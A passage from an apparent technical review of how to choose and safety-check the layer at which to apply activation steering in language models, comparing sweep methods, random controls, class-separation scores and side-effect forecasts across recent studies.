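3. Measure the average length $r_\ell$ of the unsteered residual stream at each layer, leaving out the first token. Then steer each layer at several relative strengths $\eta$, such as 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, by setting the coefficient to $\alpha_\ell = \eta\, r_\ell / \|v_\ell\|$.
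4. At each layer and strength, repeat the run with about 20 random directions of the same length.
5. Record the target effect, the KL divergence from the original model on ordinary text, and the accuracy on each test. Check whether long answers end, stay on topic and avoid repetition, with a generous token limit, because cut-off answers have made harmful adapters look helpful.
6. Compare the layers at equal relative strength, and again at equal target effect.
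7. Fix the layer and the strength, then run the held-out half once.

Each layer needs to be tested at several strengths because damage can stay low until a change crosses the edge of a plateau. In a model with 32 layers, four strengths give 128 settings, and 20 random directions for each add another 2,560 runs. KL divergence takes one pass over a short text, so an operator can measure it in every run and keep the accuracy tests for the real vector and a few random ones. Every layer still needs at least one test in which the model writes out its answers with the real vector applied, because a model can predict ordinary text well and fail at arithmetic.

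Small differences between layers will mostly be noise. If steering changes whether the model is right on 10% of 500 questions, the net change in accuracy has a standard error of about 1.4 points. If all 32 layers did the same damage and their errors were independent, the layer with the smallest measured drop in accuracy would still look about 3 points better than it is, so the final figure has to come from questions that weren't used to choose the layer.

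The method needs small adjustments for other interventions. Layer ablation has no strength to vary, so each layer needs only one run. For knowledge edits, the target effect is replaced by success on the edited facts, which should include some whose subject comes at the start of the prompt. Checking the norm of each update catches edits that disable the model, and a search that takes one forward pass finds super weights, which an edit should leave unchanged. For training, a fair comparison uses bands of layers that have learned the target equally well, with more than one training run per band.

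*The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a search of this kind. Its method keeps activations from falling below a set level along one direction. The researchers varied the centre and width of the band of layers they changed in a Qwen model and in Llama 3.3 70B. They weighed the drop in harmful answers against the summed score on four tests, including GSM8K and MMLU-Pro. The best trade-off came from changing 8 adjacent layers in Qwen and 16 in Llama, at middle to late depths. A summed score can hide a large loss on one test, so the separate scores are worth keeping.

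### Why the two comparisons can disagree

Suppose an operator tests layers 10 and 22 and gets these invented results, with losses in percentage points of accuracy:

| Relative strength | Layer 10: target effect | Layer 10: loss | Layer 22: target effect | Layer 22: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 2 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.35 | 6 | 0.10 | 3 |
| 0.4 | 0.45 | 20 | 0.20 | 11 |

An operator who needs a target effect of 0.20 can get it at layer 10 with a strength of 0.1, which lowers accuracy by 2 points. Layer 22 responds so weakly to its vector that the same effect takes a strength of 0.4, which lowers accuracy by 11 points. At any given strength, though, steering layer 10 lowers accuracy more than steering layer 22, which makes layer 10 look more fragile.

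In symbols, let $T_\ell(\eta)$ be the target effect and $D_\ell(\eta)$ the loss. The comparison at equal strength ranks layers by $D_\ell(\eta)$ for one fixed $\eta$. The comparison at equal effect first finds the smallest strength that reaches the required effect $\tau$, and then ranks layers by the loss there:

$$\eta_\ell(\tau) = \min\{\eta : T_\ell(\eta) \ge \tau\}, \qquad \text{loss at equal effect} = D_\ell\big(\eta_\ell(\tau)\big).$$

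A layer that never reaches $\tau$ drops out. An operator who wants to steer one behaviour should use this ranking.

The random directions help separate a layer's general fragility from damage specific to the real vector. For example, at a strength of 0.2 they might cause a loss of 1 point at layer 10 and 2.5 points at layer 22. Most of the real vector's 6-point loss at layer 10 would then come from its particular direction, while almost any vector of the same length would have caused most of the loss at layer 22. Layer 22 would therefore be more fragile, even though the real vector does more damage at layer 10.

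### Matching random controls to the real vector

Two vectors of the same length can disturb a model's predictions by very different amounts. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, therefore match controls by their effect on unrelated text. For a small change $cv$, the KL divergence on that text is approximately

$$\tfrac12\, c^2\, v^\top F v,$$

where the matrix $F$ measures how sensitive the model's output is to each direction. Luo and colleagues searched for the coefficient $c$ that brought each vector's KL divergence on neutral prompts, over 16 tokens, to between 0.09 and 0.11.

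A control matched by KL divergence can test whether a vector affects its target more than a general disturbance would. It can also show whether a meaningful vector harms arithmetic performance more than a meaningless one that disturbs ordinary text equally. Random vectors of equal length are better for finding fragile layers by KL divergence, because the matched control holds fixed the quantity that should vary.

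Luo and colleagues steered one layer of Qwen3-14B against sycophancy and compared their vector with 320 random directions at equal KL divergence. The random directions produced 26.5% of the vector's effect on average. Raj's random controls barely moved their targets, so the effect of a random direction depends on the model and the measure. One random direction is also too few as a control. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) reports that its single random control on OLMo lowered the measured story feature by 6.6 and 7.8 points at the two highest strengths.

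Raj also used vectors built from randomly swapped answers as a control, but these can resemble the real vector. Luo and colleagues found that a quarter of 320 such vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the real one. The four that had a larger effect than the real vector all had similarities above 0.8. The average over many swapped vectors can still be near zero, because those that point along the real vector cancel those that point against it. The losses they cause may not cancel, since pushing a behaviour in either direction can do harm. A control built from swapped vectors would then look more damaging than one built from meaningless directions, so the operator should report the swapped vectors' similarity to the real vector.

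The same study shows why tests of the target behavior should include both users who are wrong and users who are right. The researchers wrote two prompts for each of 64 science facts, one from a user who had the fact wrong and one from a user who had it right. Across two models and two scoring methods, steering against sycophancy always raised the score when the user was wrong. In three of the four combinations, it lowered the score when the user was right, as it would if the vector just made the model disagree. Luo and colleagues also checked an automatic judge against three human raters. Its agreement score was 0.56, well below the 0.80 they had required in advance, so people need to grade at least a sample of long answers.

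### Predicting disturbance from the output

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, calculate how much a small change $\delta$ at layer $\ell$ will disturb the next-token probabilities:

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac12\,\delta^\top G_\ell\,\delta, \qquad G_\ell = J_\ell^\top H J_\ell.$$

The matrix $J_\ell$ describes how the remaining layers turn a small change at layer $\ell$ into a change in the final vector, and $H$ describes how a change in the final vector alters the probabilities. Nguyen and colleagues estimate such penalties from ordinary activations, whereas the penalties here follow from the model's computation.

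If $q$ is the direction in which the target concept rises fastest, and $\rho$ the required rise, the least disturbing change is

$$\delta^* = \frac{\rho}{q^\top G_\ell^\dagger q}\; G_\ell^\dagger q,$$

where $G_\ell^\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse of $G_\ell$.

The researchers used each method to change the form of a verb, for example from "run" to "runs". They matched the methods on the probability of the new form, then measured the KL divergence over all tokens outside the concept. At early and middle layers of Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-8B, five other steering methods typically caused 1.8 to 3.6 times as much divergence as FishBack. At about 75% of the depth, FishBack's advantage over the same procedure without $G_\ell$ was no longer significant.

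The comparison is between directions at the same layer. The formula does suggest a score for layers, because a random vector of relative strength $\eta$ should cause an average divergence of about

$$\frac{\eta^2 r_\ell^2\,\mathrm{tr}(G_\ell)}{2D},$$

where $D$ is the number of entries in the stream. But estimating this trace in a large model takes roughly as much work as adding a few random vectors and measuring the divergence directly. The direct measurement also covers large changes, while the formula describes only the immediate surroundings of an activation and would miss the edge of a plateau.

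### Readable, steerable and safe are different properties

A probe is a simple classifier that detects a concept from a layer's activations. Steering at the layer with the most accurate probe is a common shortcut, but it fails when probes are about equally accurate at many layers. On 4,000 factual questions in a Llama and a Qwen model, *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports probe scores within 0.01 of the maximum at every tested depth from three-eighths of the way through the model onward.

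Where the probe does have a clear peak, the peak may be in the wrong place:

| Models | Most readable | Most steerable |
|---|---|---|
| Three models for text, images and sound (*Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026)) | Relative depths 0.29, 0.81 and 1.00 | Between 0.48 and 0.74 |
| Whisper, speech recognition, speaker's sex or gender (*A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026)) | Layer 9 | Layer 23 |
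| HuBERT, speech recognition, speaker's age (same study) | Layer 13 | Layer 12 |
| MDLM, a language model that fills in text in any order (*Steering Without Breaking* (2026)) | Layer 8 | Layers 5 to 7 |

The first study treats the depth band between 0.48 and 0.74 as stable across architectures. Three layers at random depths would fall within a band this narrow about 17% of the time, so the claim needs testing on more models. The HuBERT result shows that the shortcut sometimes works, but an operator cannot tell in advance whether it will.

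A concept can be readable without being steerable because the residual stream carries information whether or not later layers use it. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering at a layer with near-optimal probes did not change the model's behaviour. The probes could detect the added signal at that layer, but it disappeared a few layers later. Steering a range of layers carried the signal through to the output.

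A layer that steers well isn't necessarily safe either, so a score for steering success can't replace a measurement of harm. A vector has a large effect where later layers respond strongly to the stream, and they may respond just as strongly to the vector's overlap with other behaviours. In Raj's experiments, side effects peaked inside the band where three of his four models steered best. The best steering layers aren't necessarily the worst choice, though, because they also need less strength, as layer 10 did in the invented example.

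### Class separation

The best-supported shortcut for finding a steerable layer is the class-separation score $d'$. It uses only the activations that the operator has already collected to build the vector. Each activation gets a position $\kappa$ along the steering direction, scaled so that examples showing the behaviour average 1 and the opposite examples average −1. With $s_+$ and $s_-$ for the spread within each group,

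$$d' = \frac{|\bar\kappa_+ - \bar\kappa_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac12\,(s_+^2 + s_-^2)}} = \frac{2}{\sqrt{\tfrac12\,(s_+^2 + s_-^2)}}.$$

If both spreads are 0.65, $d'$ is about 3.1. Dividing by the spread probably matters, because *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that the size of the difference alone did not predict how well 50 behaviours responded to steering, though it compared behaviours rather than layers.

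In November 2026 Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, tested $d'$ on five behaviours in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5-9B. A full sweep over layers 10 to 31 with five coefficients took 110 steered runs. Steering only the layer with the highest $d'$ took five runs, and trying the top three layers took 15. The figures are the median share of the best layer's gain that each shortcut recovered:

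| Task and source of the activations | Top layer | Best of top three |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, answer letter | 83% | 97% |
| Free text, average over the response | 89% | 100% |
| Free text, last token before the response | 80% | 99% |
| Free text, last token of the response | 33% | 90% |

These are good results for so little work, but some failures don't show up in the medians. With activations from just before the response, steering Llama towards hallucination scored 0.44 at the top-ranked layer, 0.60 at the best of the top three and 0.97 at the best layer overall. Neighbouring layers tend to give similar results, so a few middle layers picked at random would probably recover part of the gain too.

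Hundia and colleagues checked the free text for fluency and rejected any setting where four or more of the 32 answers were unreadable. They did not measure knowledge or arithmetic, and a fluency filter would miss the kind of loss that Herbster and colleagues found on MMLU. The formula for $d'$ does not account for unrelated abilities either. It also does not reflect the length of the residual stream, since multiplying every activation at a layer by ten leaves $d'$ the same.

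Henry's similar ratio had already failed to pick out the best layers for directional ablation.

### Forecasting side effects

Ong, Sim and colleagues predict side effects directly in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (August 2026). They first measured side effects in Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B by steering about 50 behaviours in each model and having a judge model score the answers on 67 behaviours, including conciseness, empathy and the habit of giving examples. Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs of steered and scored behaviours showed a significant side effect, typically 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale. In a small control, steering in random directions moved the scores by only about 0.007 points.

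This took about 128,000 steered answers per model. The forecast needs at most about 2,000 ordinary answers and no steering. From these, the researchers fit a matrix $W$ that predicts the activations four to five layers after the steered one, and a probe $r_j$ for each behaviour $j$. The forecast effect of steering with vector $v_i$ is

$$\hat M_{ij} = (W v_i)^\top r_j.$$

The forecast correctly predicted the direction, up or down, of 68% to 78% of the side effects it ranked in the strongest tenth. Always guessing the more common direction was right for 50% to 58% of them. Over whole profiles, the rank correlation between forecast and measurement was only 0.27 to 0.39, although the measurements were reliable enough to allow a correlation of about 0.8 to 0.9.

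The forecast also predicts the direction of a behaviour's shift better than the size. The size depends mainly on which behaviour is shifting, whatever the operator steers. A behaviour's average shift under other steering vectors identified the largest side effects better than the forecast did, but measuring that average requires steering the model.

The usual check, the cosine similarity between two steering vectors, did worse than the forecast on every model. One reason is that two behaviours often affect each other in opposite directions. Steering Gemma 3 4B towards thoroughness made it admit uncertainty more often, but steering it towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Similarity is the same whichever vector comes first, so it must be wrong about one of these effects. Raj found that similarity weakly predicted the direction of a side effect, with a rank correlation of 0.29,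 but gave almost no indication of its size.

Ong and colleagues tested their forecasts against real side effects, a check that most layer scores have not had. But they steered only one layer per model, just before the middle, which they chose because steering worked there. They also kept the strength low enough to avoid broken text, and they measured changes in style and behavior, not losses of knowledge or arithmetic ability. An operator could fit a separate $W$ for each layer and add up the predicted side effects, but it is an open question whether changing the layer with the smallest total would do the least damage.

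### The best layer changes with the prompt

A single best layer is only best on average across prompts. In *Where to Steer*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) looked for the best layer for each prompt on 13 behaviours. They measured steerability, which is how fast the model's preference between two answers shifts as the steering coefficient rises. The best layer for a prompt was on average 3.8 layers from the best fixed layer in Llama 2 7B Chat and 6.5 in Qwen1.5 14B Chat. Using each prompt's own best layer would have raised steerability by 55% in Llama and 86% in Qwen, though part of that gain comes from picking the best of 32 or 40 noisy results, one per layer.

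An operator doesn't know the best layer for a new prompt, so the researchers trained a small network to guess it from the prompt's text. With ordinary steering vectors, this raised average steerability from 1.26 to 1.50 in Llama and from 1.49 to 1.68 in Qwen. The improvement held when they added text to the system message or the user's message that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. The researchers checked free-text answers for fluency, repetition and coherence and found no substantial decline, but they did not test other abilities. Choosing the layer by prompt makes the safety check longer, because the operator has to test every layer the network might pick.

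A fixed rule for choosing layers can fail badly on reworded prompts. Le and Le (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models*, tested LayerNavigator, which adds a class-separation score to a measure of how consistently the example pairs point the same way. They changed the prompts with synonyms, misspellings and substituted words that roughly kept the meaning. These are the results for Qwen3-14B with vectors built from average differences:

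| Behaviour | Layers between LayerNavigator's choice and the best layer, original prompts | Same distance, reworded prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Following a religion | 1 | 8.7 |
| Conscientiousness | 1 | 15 |
| Self-improvement | 2 | 17 |

LayerNavigator's choice moved by only 0.7 to 5 layers on average, so the best layer must have moved by at least 7 to 11. Some of that movement may be noise, because steering worked poorly on the reworded prompts and a weak effect makes the layers hard to rank. The test is also harsher than ordinary use, because Le and Le searched for the wordings that most weakened the steered behaviour.

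The two results are compatible because Gadgil and colleagues changed the text around the question, while Le and Le changed the question itself. The held-out prompts for the direct test should include other wordings and subjects. When Raj built sycophancy vectors from questions on one subject and applied them to another, the vectors kept a median of 46.5% of their effect, counting only cases where steering clearly worked on the original subject. A layer that needs twice the steering strength on new subjects may no longer be the least damaging.

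### Which scores have faced a test against damage

| Score | What it predicted | Test against measured damage |
|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | Where a concept is readable | None |
| $d'$ (Hundia and colleagues) | Which layers steer well | Fluency only |
| LayerNavigator (Le and Le) | Which layer steers well on unchanged prompts | None |
| Layer choice by prompt (Gadgil and colleagues) | Which layer steers well for each prompt | Text quality only |
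| Side-effect forecasts (Ong and colleagues) | Which way other behaviours shift | Yes, at one layer per model |
| Output geometry (Wang and colleagues) | Which direction disturbs other tokens least | Yes, by KL divergence, between directions at the same layer |
| Gradient score for edits (Datta and colleagues) | Which layer takes an edit well | Yes, by locality, with mixed results |
| Relative error ratio (Basu and colleagues) | Perplexity after removing a layer | Yes, across layers, with weak to moderate correlations |

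Only the last score is meant to rank layers by damage, and it does so weakly and only for removal. For adapters, two scores based on weights and gradients identified the band of layers in Qwen2.5 7B where training gave the worst results. Nguyen and colleagues' measure of disturbed activations closely tracked benchmark losses in one model, so it is worth testing at every layer.

The scores that take less compute can still shorten the direct test. An operator can use $d'$ to drop layers where steering would hardly work, since a layer that never reaches the target effect is useless even if it is safe. The remaining layers need the full set of damage measurements. Those runs also provide most of the activations that the scores require, so anyone who runs a full sweep can check with little extra compute whether using any of the scores would have led to the same choice of layers.
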